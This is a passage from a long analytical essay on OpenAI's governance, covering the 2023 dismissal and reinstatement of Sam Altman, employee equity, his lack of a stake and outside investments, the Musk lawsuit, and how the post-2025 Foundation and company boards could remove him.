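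### The directors who could have refused

Only the directors who had dismissed Altman had the legal power to reinstate him. Removing him and Brockman had left a board of four. Under the 2016 bylaws, three of them had to attend for any decision to count, and only directors could elect new directors. If Toner and McCauley had stayed away, D'Angelo and Sutskever would have lacked the quorum to elect a new board or reinstate Altman. Taylor said at the trial that the outgoing board "technically" appointed the new one.

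In a shareholder revolt, Alder, the invented founder with 51% of the votes, could replace a hostile board without its consent. Altman and his supporters instead had to persuade at least one of two directors who thought he shouldn't be running the company. They had about four days to do it before customers and staff began to leave. They succeeded because those directors came to believe refusing would damage the charity's mission more than giving in would.

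### Employees' equity and the share sale

Altman had no shares in OpenAI, but hundreds of other people there had equity and stood to lose a lot if the company collapsed. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the dismissal coincided with a tender offer, in which outside investors buy employees' equity for cash. A buyer who had agreed to a price for a company led by Altman might well have reconsidered after 17 November. Employees whose equity was otherwise hard to sell could then have lost the chance to pay for a house.

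The Aestas agreement complicates the incentive. A grant vested over four years, with a quarter vesting on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly instalments. Suppose an engineer had received units worth $2 million exactly two years earlier, so that half had vested. If the engineer resigned, the company could require them to withdraw. Withdrawal would cancel the unvested half, and the vested half as well unless the engineer signed a general release of legal claims within 60 days.

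Equity therefore gave employees strong reasons both to want OpenAI to survive and not to leave it. Equity alone made the letter's threat to leave less believable. The threat became serious once someone else was prepared to compensate employees for what they would lose. Microsoft estimated that taking on Altman and his team could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar, which links the figure to AI companies' heavy use of stock in pay.

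There is little direct evidence of what employees were thinking. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had worried about losing his own equity, and he said he had not. But Sutskever was a co-founder and a director, so he isn't representative of more junior employees, who may have needed the money more. The share sale probably made some difference to the 700 people who signed, but nobody has shown how many of them would have signed without it.

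### Microsoft's computers and Microsoft's jobs

Microsoft had leverage because it supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models and because it could hire OpenAI's people. The testimony about that weekend is mostly about the hiring. Toner said the offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She said it made the threats to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand reinstatement.

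The board had dismissed Altman to keep control of powerful AI, and it would have lost almost all of that control if the staff had left for Microsoft. The charity would still have controlled OpenAI, but hardly anyone would have worked there, and the same researchers would have been building the same technology for an ordinary profit-making company.

The computers mattered mainly because they made the job offer plausible. Researchers who leave together normally have to find money and machines before they can start work, and Microsoft already had both, along with a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella didn't need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's supply, and the accounts of his testimony don't describe him doing so. He presented the offer as a defensive move to stop the group from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI, and to "hang on to the band", as quoted in Courthouse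 News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Toner's account deserves a lot of weight, because she was one of the directors whose decision Microsoft's job offer changed. It is also convenient for a director who gave in, since it blames a company worth trillions of dollars. The offer can't be the whole explanation, because the first resignations came on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job.

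### What the board didn't explain

The directors had prepared for the vote but for very little after it. Toner testified that the board had not given Altman or Brockman a chance to tell their side, pulled their personnel files, or asked investors or customers for their views. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

Sutskever's memo claimed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, for similar behaviour. Sutskever said he had heard this from Murati, who was passing on what another executive had told her, and that he had not checked it with that executive. The memo named other people whom the directors might want to talk to, but he never discussed following this up with them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned the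 importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters, though he had not learned anything that changed his view of the events.

After the announcement, the directors still said very little. Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning and could not get a clear reason from them afterwards. He suspected jealousy or a misunderstanding, and called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which helps explain why nobody had prepared anything to tell them.

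Secrecy before the vote was defensible, because a director who interviewed Altman's subordinates would probably have alerted him. That reason no longer applied once the board announced its decision. The board had a 52-page memo and could have given employees at least a few examples from it, although that would have exposed Murati as the source and might have invited a lawsuit. Its silence left employees to choose between a boss they knew and four directors many had probably never met.

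### Loyalty, and fear of a collapse

Some people clearly left out of loyalty. Brockman gave up his job within hours, with no known job offer. But the testimony of two of OpenAI's most senior people doesn't fit an explanation based on affection for Altman.

Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, was at times deceptive, and was "creating chaos". She nevertheless wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust* (2026). She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Murati had supplied most of the evidence for the dismissal, and Toner was scathing about her response in a deposition. Toner said Murati had waited to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind", a remark quoted in Big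 Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* (2026). Toner also said Murati had not been interested in explaining to her team what part her own conversations had played in the decision.

Sutskever changed sides for much the same reason as Murati. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), he told the court he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Neither said the accusations had turned out to be false.

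Fear of this kind is self-reinforcing. The more colleagues an employee expected to be at Microsoft by Christmas, the less reason they had to stay, because equity in a half-empty company isn't worth much. Once the first few hundred had signed the letter, signing was the safe choice even for people who had doubts about Altman, and they would lose nothing by it if he came back.

A few loyal colleagues left first, the board failed to give everyone else a reason to stay, and Microsoft's offer then made a mass departure possible. I would read the events differently if the offer had come first. Because employees and investors held equity, nearly everyone except Altman, who had none, had more to lose from a collapse. In a charity with no equity and no rich partner, the same vote might well have stood. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, similarly credits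 the reinstatement to a powerful investor-supplier and "an irreplaceable labor force".

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, announced its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to the board, and added three new directors.

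According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, that its public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, and that it had not foreseen how much the dismissal would destabilise the company. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman. It also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

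The bylaws don't require the standard implied by that last phrase. The board could dismiss an officer without any cause, so it didn't need conduct bad enough to make dismissal compulsory. The summary also doesn't establish whether Altman had misled the directors, because it confirms only that the statement accurately gave the board's reasons, not that those reasons were true.

OpenAI did not publish the report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The lawyers also worked for a board that owed its seats to the reversal and had to work with Altman every day. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who hired the firm, but that he had been too removed from the review to judge it.

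In hindsight, the summary's most doubtful finding is that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment unsuitable for developing safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. McCauley testified that the directors doubted their ability to oversee the company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. The summary doesn't distinguish between alarm about a particular product and worry that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them about any product. The finding may be compatible with both accounts if the directors had only the second concern.

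### The directors' defence and their critics

Toner and McCauley defended the dismissal at the trial in 2026. Toner said that there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said that Altman had not told the board about the decision to release ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about that release. (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness.)

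McCauley argued that the nonprofit board's job was to oversee the for-profit company beneath it, and that the directors relied on the company's chief executive for information. If they couldn't trust that information, they couldn't oversee the company, however well it was performing. On this view, the board did what its structure existed to allow, in a situation where the research on successful chief executives suggests an ordinary board would probably not have acted.

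Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board, spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how it had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Most of the directors' other critics also focus on the handling. A person can accept every accusation in the memo and still think it reckless to dismiss the head of a company that size on second-hand evidence, with no plan for the staff or the main investor. Toner's remark about the mission made matters worse, though it had some logic, since a charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose and the company's own agreement put that purpose ahead of profit. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

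Others were more troubled by the reversal than by the dismissal. The consumer group Public Citizen cited the reversal in a letter to California's attorney general, asking whether the nonprofit was now effectively under the control of the business it claimed to control.

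## Sam Altman's missing stake: what he lacks and what he has

Altman had no OpenAI shares to lose in November 2023, and he still has none. Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that the company's roughly 4,000 employees receive an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based pay, while Altman has a salary of $76,000 and no equity.

### Why he took no shares

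At first Altman had no shares to take, because OpenAI was a nonprofit whose charter ruled out stock. That changed in March 2019, when the company announced a capped-profit subsidiary (OpenAI, 2019). Under the rules it announced at the same time, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at once. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any payout to investors and employees.

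The limit applied to the board as a whole, not specifically to the chief executive. The board had eight members in March 2019, so up to three could hold stakes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were the only directors who worked at OpenAI, and all three could have taken equity if none of the outside directors had any. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six, which reduced the limit to two. Brockman and Sutskever both had equity by then, so if the rule still applied, Altman could have taken a stake only if one of them gave theirs up or the board grew.

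Having no equity also gave Altman slightly more formal power in the boardroom, because he could vote on questions where Brockman and Sutskever, who held equity, could not.

Altman publicly presented his choice not to hold equity as a matter of motivation, telling a Senate hearing in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI," and adding, "I do this because I love it." *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) quotes a former employee who said Altman had long used his lack of equity as a sign of OpenAI's good intentions.

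In a Vanity Fair interview published on 5 October 2026, Altman called his decision not to take equity in OpenAI a mistake, because most people don't think about the world that way, and described having no equity as a "big trust-destroying thing". Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reports that he wished he had just taken the stock. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman replied that this "would be closer to true", then said he did it because it was the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

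Altman has what he called a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI through an old investment connected with Y Combinator. He didn't give a figure. An indirect holding like this can pay him if OpenAI does well, but it would not normally give him a say in how the shares are voted.

### The 7% proposal

In September 2024, OpenAI was working on a plan to turn its main business into a for-profit benefit corporation, and Altman was to receive equity for the first time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman*. Bloomberg reported that the company was considering giving him a 7% stake. OpenAI was then raising money at a $150 billion valuation, which would have made the stake worth $10.5 billion.

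Altman told staff at a meeting that week that reports of a large stake were "just not true", according to Quartz. He also said there were "no current plans" to give him equity, according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, was more guarded, saying the directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would benefit the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. Both statements can be true, since a board can discuss giving equity without planning to do so.

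Investors were pressing for Altman to take a stake. He and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that investors were worried about his having none. A person familiar with the talks told Goldman and colleagues that Altman was pushing back, arguing that anyone who didn't understand his motivation shouldn't invest. The investors' reasoning was the simplest form of the alignment theory, that a founder with "skin in the game" gains and loses alongside them.

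A 7% stake was modest by start-up standards. Jody Thelander, who runs a compensation consultancy, put the median stake at about 6.5% for male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million. Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. Tracy Barba, who directs venture and equity ethics at a Santa Clara University centre, worried that investors and company leaders would put financial returns ahead of AI's long-term effects on society.

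The investors' worry looks weaker in hindsight. OpenAI's valuation rose from $150 billion to $852 billion in about 18 months while Altman held no direct stake. An AI boom caused much of that increase, but Altman did not need shares to care about the company's growth.

Altman confirmed in the October 2026 interview that he still held no direct equity. OpenAI had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). The next month it appointed the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, as directors, and it could list in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026. The board could still grant him stock before the company lists, and OpenAI would have to disclose the grant in its public prospectus.

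### What 7% would have added

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 7% of the company would be worth about $59.6 billion. Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026) reports that OpenAI was discussing a $1.2 trillion valuation with investors in September, at which 7% would be worth $84 billion.

A 7% stake granted in 2024 would have shrunk by now, because selling new shares reduces every existing holder's percentage. If the number of shares had grown by a quarter since the grant, Altman would own 5.6%, worth $47.7 billion at the March valuation. That is more than 14 times his fortune, which Forbes put at $3.3 billion in September 2026.

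The same shares would not have given Altman any votes for directors. The nonprofit holds a special class of stock, Class N, that lets its board appoint and dismiss the company's directors, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Alder, the invented founder, also owned 7%, but could replace the whole board because each of those shares carried 14 votes.

The answer might have been different under the 2024 plan, which would have made the nonprofit a minority shareholder. If ordinary stock had elected the directors at one vote per share, Altman would have had 7% of the vote, which could decide a close election but would not be enough to reverse a dismissal.

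A 7% stake would also have put Altman above the 2% threshold for suing a public benefit corporation over its balancing duty. If dismissed, he could have sued alone, arguing, for instance, that the directors had ignored the mission when they replaced him. He would probably have lost, because Delaware's courts give such boards wide discretion, but a lawsuit from a famous founder can be a serious nuisance to a company that needs to raise money.

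### Helion, Reddit and the others

Most of Altman's fortune comes from other companies, several of which do business with OpenAI. In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo listed nine such companies in which Altman held or had held a stake. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the main values at the end of 2025. GeekWire gives the price of the Reddit deal, and Confino's *Sam Altman’s decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion* (2024) gives the value of the Reddit shares before Altman sold them.

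| Company | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy, nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion, roughly a third of the company | A 2024 agreement on future power, and a second agreement in March 2026 |
| Stripe, payments software | $633 million | A deal, terms not reported |
| Retro Biosciences, anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | A deal, terms not reported |
| Cerebras, computer chips | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
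| Reddit, discussion website | Over $1 billion in October 2024, sold by the end of 2025 | A $200 million data deal in 2024 |

The four stakes he still held add up to nearly $2.6 billion. Forbes's estimates of his whole fortune in 2026 ranged from $3.3 billion to $4 billion, so perhaps two-thirds or more of his wealth was in companies that had dealings with OpenAI. (Forbes may value the private companies differently, so this is only a rough proportion.)

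Helion matters most. Altman first invested in 2015, became chair of its board that year, and invested another $375 million in 2021. The company has no revenue, and nobody has yet built a commercially viable fusion plant. Its value therefore depends on investors' expectations, which a famous customer could raise long before Helion delivers any electricity. OpenAI has never bought or received power from Helion. Altman described the 2024 agreement as a way to have the opportunity to do so later.

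Reddit was a more ordinary business. Altman was its third-largest shareholder, with 8.7%, when it filed to go public in February 2024, according to Robison (2024). OpenAI announced its content partnership with Reddit that May.

These holdings have attracted political attention. The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 to ask how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest, and named Helion. It wanted to be sure that nobody was using charitable donations to inflate the value of companies in which an executive had an interest. Days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock listings, to examine OpenAI's documents closely. Neither the committee nor the attorneys general have shown that Altman broke any law.

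### What recusal covered

Recusal means standing aside from a decision in which one has an interest. GeekWire reports that when Molo asked what this had meant in practice with Helion, Altman said he had taken no part in deciding whether to go ahead or in approving the final terms. He said he had been recused on both sides of the 2024 agreement and had not signed it.

But Altman had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. He agreed that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went to securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this while chairing an energy company. He left Helion's board in March 2026, as the two companies explored a larger deal.

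Altman was more directly involved with Reddit. Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman answered that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best. Other people were in the room, and the board was to approve the final terms.

Recusal of this kind keeps the chief executive out of the final decision on a deal, but he can still suggest the partner and, in Reddit's case, do some of the bargaining. The employees who handle the rest report to him and know that he owns a third of the company they are negotiating with. The safeguard therefore depends on directors who know enough about his investments to refuse a bad deal.

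Business Today (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 felt they could not judge how he might profit from OpenAI's deals, because he had not made proper disclosures. The new board later tightened its conflict policies and set up an audit committee but never published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules now cover the early stages of a negotiation.

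### Whether owning nothing removes the conflict

The best argument for Altman's arrangement is that a stake in OpenAI would affect nearly every decision he makes. If he owned 7%, delaying a model for safety tests or turning down a lucrative customer could cost him hundreds of millions of dollars. He could not recuse himself from such decisions and still run the company, but deals with Helion come up only occasionally, and other people can handle them. Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission first even if its share price "falls a lot", and that is easier to believe from someone who wouldn't personally lose much.

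Critics reply that Altman still has a conflict of interest, through shares in OpenAI's suppliers rather than in OpenAI itself. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $90 million, for example, Helion's owners would gain that amount, and about $30 million of it would be Altman's. He owns essentially none of OpenAI, so he would bear none of its loss.

The 7% grant would have left most of Altman's supplier conflict in place. His share of OpenAI's loss would have been $6.3 million, so he would still have come out $23.7 million ahead. Overpaying would have remained profitable for him unless his stake in OpenAI were as large as his stake in Helion, about a third. The grant would also have added a new conflict between the mission and his own wealth.

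The critics are right about where Altman's financial interests lie, but investors' preferred remedy doesn't address the problem. Selling his outside holdings would, and he has already sold his Reddit shares. Helion shares are much harder to sell, and forcing him to sell them would punish him for backing a risky company years before OpenAI needed its electricity. Appointing an independent negotiator who reports directly to the board would be less drastic, though Helion would presumably still know that it was dealing with Altman's company.

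Neither argument accounts for Altman's interest in the job itself. If he values the work and its influence more than money, as he says, he has a strong reason to resist dismissal whether or not he owns a stake.

### Greg Brockman's shares

Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the opposite choice. Forbes put his fortune at $25.5 billion in September 2026, nearly eight times Altman's. That made him the 45th-richest person in the United States and the richest newcomer to the magazine's annual list. Huxiu reports that almost all of the money is a stake of just under 3% in OpenAI, and that about $471 million is in Stripe. *Chi è Greg Brockman* (Park, 2026) describes his rise.

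His stake doesn't elect directors, so it gives him no more protection from dismissal than Altman has. It may be large enough for him to sue alone over the balance between profit and public benefit, which Altman can't do.

Brockman's equity also gives him far more to lose in a fight that damages the company. He nevertheless put it at risk in November 2023 by resigning within hours of Altman's dismissal, evidently out of friendship or confidence that Altman would win. As president he now oversees both computing infrastructure and products, so a board that wanted to replace Altman would probably have to consider what Brockman would do.

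### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk asked a federal court to remove Altman without the help of directors or stockholders. He had given OpenAI $38 million when it was a charity, and he accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by building a business on top of it. His claims included unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of money given for a charitable purpose.

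Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the conversion OpenAI completed in October 2025. He also sought up to $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, although Reuters put the figure at $150 billion.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had donated without conditions, and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Microsoft also argued that Musk had supported a conversion at the time and had wanted sole control.

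Altman's lack of equity made it harder to argue that he had enriched himself, since he had taken no direct stake in the business he was accused of stealing. This was presumably why Molo spent so long on Helion and Reddit. He argued that Altman had used his position at OpenAI to raise the value of his own investments.

The evidence against Brockman was more direct. In a 2017 diary, which became one of the most damaging exhibits, he asked himself what would make him a billion dollars. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit then, and its founders were arguing about whether to add a for-profit arm and whether Musk should control it. Brockman testified that he had wanted his work at OpenAI to be worth something.

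On 18 May 2026 nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, because any harm he suffered came before the legal cutoff date for his claims, The American Bazaar reports. They deliberated for two hours. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it, according to The Decoder (2026).

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. That court does not appear to have ruled yet. He has a point, because the verdict rests on the date of the lawsuit and does not settle whether anyone enriched themselves improperly. If the appeal succeeds, the case could resume, including his demand for Altman's removal.

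### What a board has to bargain with

Boards of ordinary companies seldom rely on dismissal alone. They can withhold a bonus or tie a stock grant to targets. When they want a chief executive to go, they can offer to let unvested shares vest in exchange for a quiet resignation and a promise not to sue. If $50 million of stock hasn't vested, that offer is worth $50 million to the chief executive.

OpenAI's board can't make Altman an offer like that. He has no grant to forfeit, and if the board stopped his salary for a year, he would lose $76,000, which an average employee receives in stock in under three weeks. In November 2023 he could prepare to move to Microsoft without risking any OpenAI stock, while hundreds of colleagues who threatened to follow him were risking theirs.

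Altman's lack of shares doesn't make him easier to outvote, since even the 7% stake would not have helped him elect directors. It does mean that the directors would not face a rich, dismissed founder with a right to sue, but they also lack the most common way to persuade a leader to leave without a fight.

They could still create some leverage by granting stock that vests slowly. A grant of 1% at the March valuation would be worth $8.5 billion. If it vested in equal parts over four years, dismissal after the first year would cost Altman about $6.4 billion. He says he regrets not taking equity, so he might well accept. But he would then have billions of dollars at stake in decisions where profit and safety conflict, which the 2019 rule was meant to prevent.

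Being dismissed might also cost Altman money through Helion, if his successor were less interested in buying its electricity. Directors could hardly threaten him with that loss, because doing so would mean treating OpenAI's power contracts as part of his pay.

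## OpenAI since October 2025: a foundation that elects the company's directors

The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 controlled the whole organisation directly. Since 28 October 2025, OpenAI has had two boards. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the directors of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and those directors employ the chief executive.

OpenAI had first proposed, in December 2024, that the company run itself while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health and education. By February 2025 it was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were also pressing for the nonprofit to stay in control. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the recapitalization for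 over a year, then promised not to object in return for a list of commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### Money in one class of stock, control in another

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All of them own ordinary stock, so their stakes rise and fall in value together. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years.

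The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, not its 26% stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI provides that for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. If the Foundation sold half its ordinary shares, it would still choose every director.

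The power to elect the company's directors is weaker than what the nonprofit had before. Until October 2025, its board could dismiss the chief executive of the whole group by its own vote. Now the board has to act through the company's directors, and if they refuse, it has to replace them first.

The Foundation also has a financial stake in the decision. If dismissing a popular chief executive cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion at the closing valuation, and its warrant would be less likely to pay out. Its directors owe their duty to the mission rather than to the endowment, but they could reasonably argue that a loss that large would harm the mission.

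### Six decisions that need the Foundation's approval

A right to elect directors is worth little if the company can dilute it or write it out of the charter. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company therefore needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

1. Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines.
2. Amend the article of its charter that states the mission.
3. Agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which normally means a merger or sale that hands over control, or sell material assets.
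4. Issue more Class N stock.
5. Issue or create any other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B stock.
6. Change the charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately, including by means of a merger.

The fourth and fifth protections matter most for removing a leader. Without them, a company board that feared the Foundation could issue enough voting stock to a friendly investor to outvote the Foundation. The sixth stops the board from reaching the same result by amendment. The third prevents a sale of the business to a buyer who would keep the chief executive, but it would not have stopped the staff from leaving, as they threatened to do in November 2023.

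An exception lets the company issue Class B stock in an acquisition, or authorise more of it, without the Foundation's approval. The exception would be needed only if Class B might otherwise count as stock with a vote on directors. Since only the Foundation appoints directors, the most likely explanation is that Class B holders can vote on removing them.

### Who else can remove a director

Both attorneys general described the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", and neither used that word for its power to remove them. The difference is deliberate. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which cites Article V of the company's charter, explains that a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can also remove directors. The other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. (Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers,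 advocates and former OpenAI staff who opposed the restructuring.)

This departs from Delaware's default rule, under which only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. The power is still hard to use. Assuming one vote per share, the stockholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the vote at closing, and about nine-tenths of those votes would have been needed to remove a director. Without Microsoft they held only 47%, so any removal that the Foundation opposed would have needed Microsoft's support.

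New share issues have probably changed these figures. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which is about 23% of the company at its March valuation of $852 billion. As that stake shrinks, fewer of the other stockholders have to agree.

Even a successful vote would not put investors in charge, because on a board of nine they could remove only three directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Unlike the invented founder Alder, they could not reinstate a dismissed chief executive. They could remove directors who led the dismissal, and a director who expects that may hesitate to dismiss the chief executive. Not For Private Gain raised the related concern that investors would use the power against directors they thought too attached to the mission.

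### Altman's three posts

Altman is the company's chief executive and a director of both the company and the Foundation. Removing him from one post does not automatically remove him from the others, and each post has its own procedure.

Before July 2026 the Foundation's eight directors were Altman, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Dina reports that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards that July. In September the AI researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. If neither board has changed since, the Foundation has eleven directors and the company has nine, of whom only Altman is an employee.

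OpenAI's October 2025 bylaws require a two-thirds vote of the non-employee directors to remove the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' summary of an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. There are now eight such directors, so removing Altman takes six votes, and three directors can block it.

Shopifreaks adds that in May 2026 Altman needed only two allies. Under the rule as described he needed three, because there were then six outside directors and four votes would have dismissed him. Two would have been enough if the rule counted all seven voting directors, including Altman. This no longer matters much, because on a board of nine he needs three allies on either count.

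Shopifreaks also notes that only a little over a third of S&P 500 companies still had supermajority rules in 2024. Such rules usually apply to stockholder votes, and a rule that makes it harder for directors to dismiss their own chief executive seems much less common.

The Foundation can remove Altman from the company's board by voting its Class N stock. The Foundation's own board decides how to vote that stock, which requires six of its eleven directors at a fully attended meeting unless the Foundation's rules set a higher threshold. The stockholders could also remove him by a two-thirds vote, but his fellow directors on the company's board cannot.

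Under the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, removing Sam Altman as a director of the Foundation again would take six of eleven votes. The Foundation may have changed these bylaws during the restructuring.

| Altman's post | Who can remove him | Votes needed if everyone takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The company's board | Six of the eight directors who are not employees |
| Company director | The Foundation | Six of its eleven directors |
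| Company director | The stockholders | Two-thirds of the vote |
| Foundation director | The Foundation's directors | Six of eleven, under the 2016 bylaws |

The two-thirds rule protects Altman from the company's board much better than it protects him from the Foundation's. Suppose that the eight outside directors of the company split four against four. A motion to dismiss him would fall two votes short. But Kolter and Christiano vote on the Foundation's board, and if both sided with his opponents there, the opponents would have six votes out of eleven. They could then:

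1. Use the Class N stock to remove Altman and two of his supporters from the company's board, which would leave six directors.
2. Have the four opponents on that board dismiss him as chief executive, since four of six is exactly two-thirds.
3. Remove him from the Foundation's board.

Altman would probably hear about an attempt to remove him in advance, because a meeting of the Foundation's board requires notice. But under the 2016 bylaws, his opponents could avoid giving notice by first signing a written consent that removed him and his allies from the Foundation's board.

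Directors may be much less willing to do this than to vote on an ordinary motion. They would have to remove two colleagues as well as the chief executive, and staff and investors would see this as a purge. The two-thirds rule may therefore protect Altman in practice, even against a Foundation majority that could legally bypass it.

Perlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'* that Musk wanted a court to remove OpenAI's chief executive instead. He announced this only in April 2026, weeks before the trial, and OpenAI objected to the late change. After the jury's verdict on timing, the court did not need to rule on the request.

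### What the attorneys general asked for

Several conditions in the California memorandum affect who would decide whether to dismiss an OpenAI chief executive and on what grounds, though the memorandum does not require OpenAI to consult the attorney general first.

Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board itself decides who meets this test. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. A customer's chief executive does not work for Altman but may prefer not to upset an important supplier.

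The company must also have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each made up only of independent directors. Altman therefore cannot sit on the committee that proposes new company directors. He does sit on the Foundation's board, which appoints them, and the memorandum does not bar him from voting there, though OpenAI's unpublished conflict-of-interest policy might.

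The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock. If the notice leaves out material facts, the 21 days do not start. The notice requirement gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no veto. It also keeps a friendly Foundation board from easily and quietly giving away its power over the chief executive.

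The attorneys general supervise charities, so they could in principle also intervene if the Foundation failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission, as Not For Private Gain argued. An attorney general would probably need strong evidence to argue in court that a board had a duty, not just a right, to dismiss someone.

On safety and security questions, the company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On all other questions, they balance stockholders' interests with the mission and other interests, as directors of a public benefit corporation usually do.

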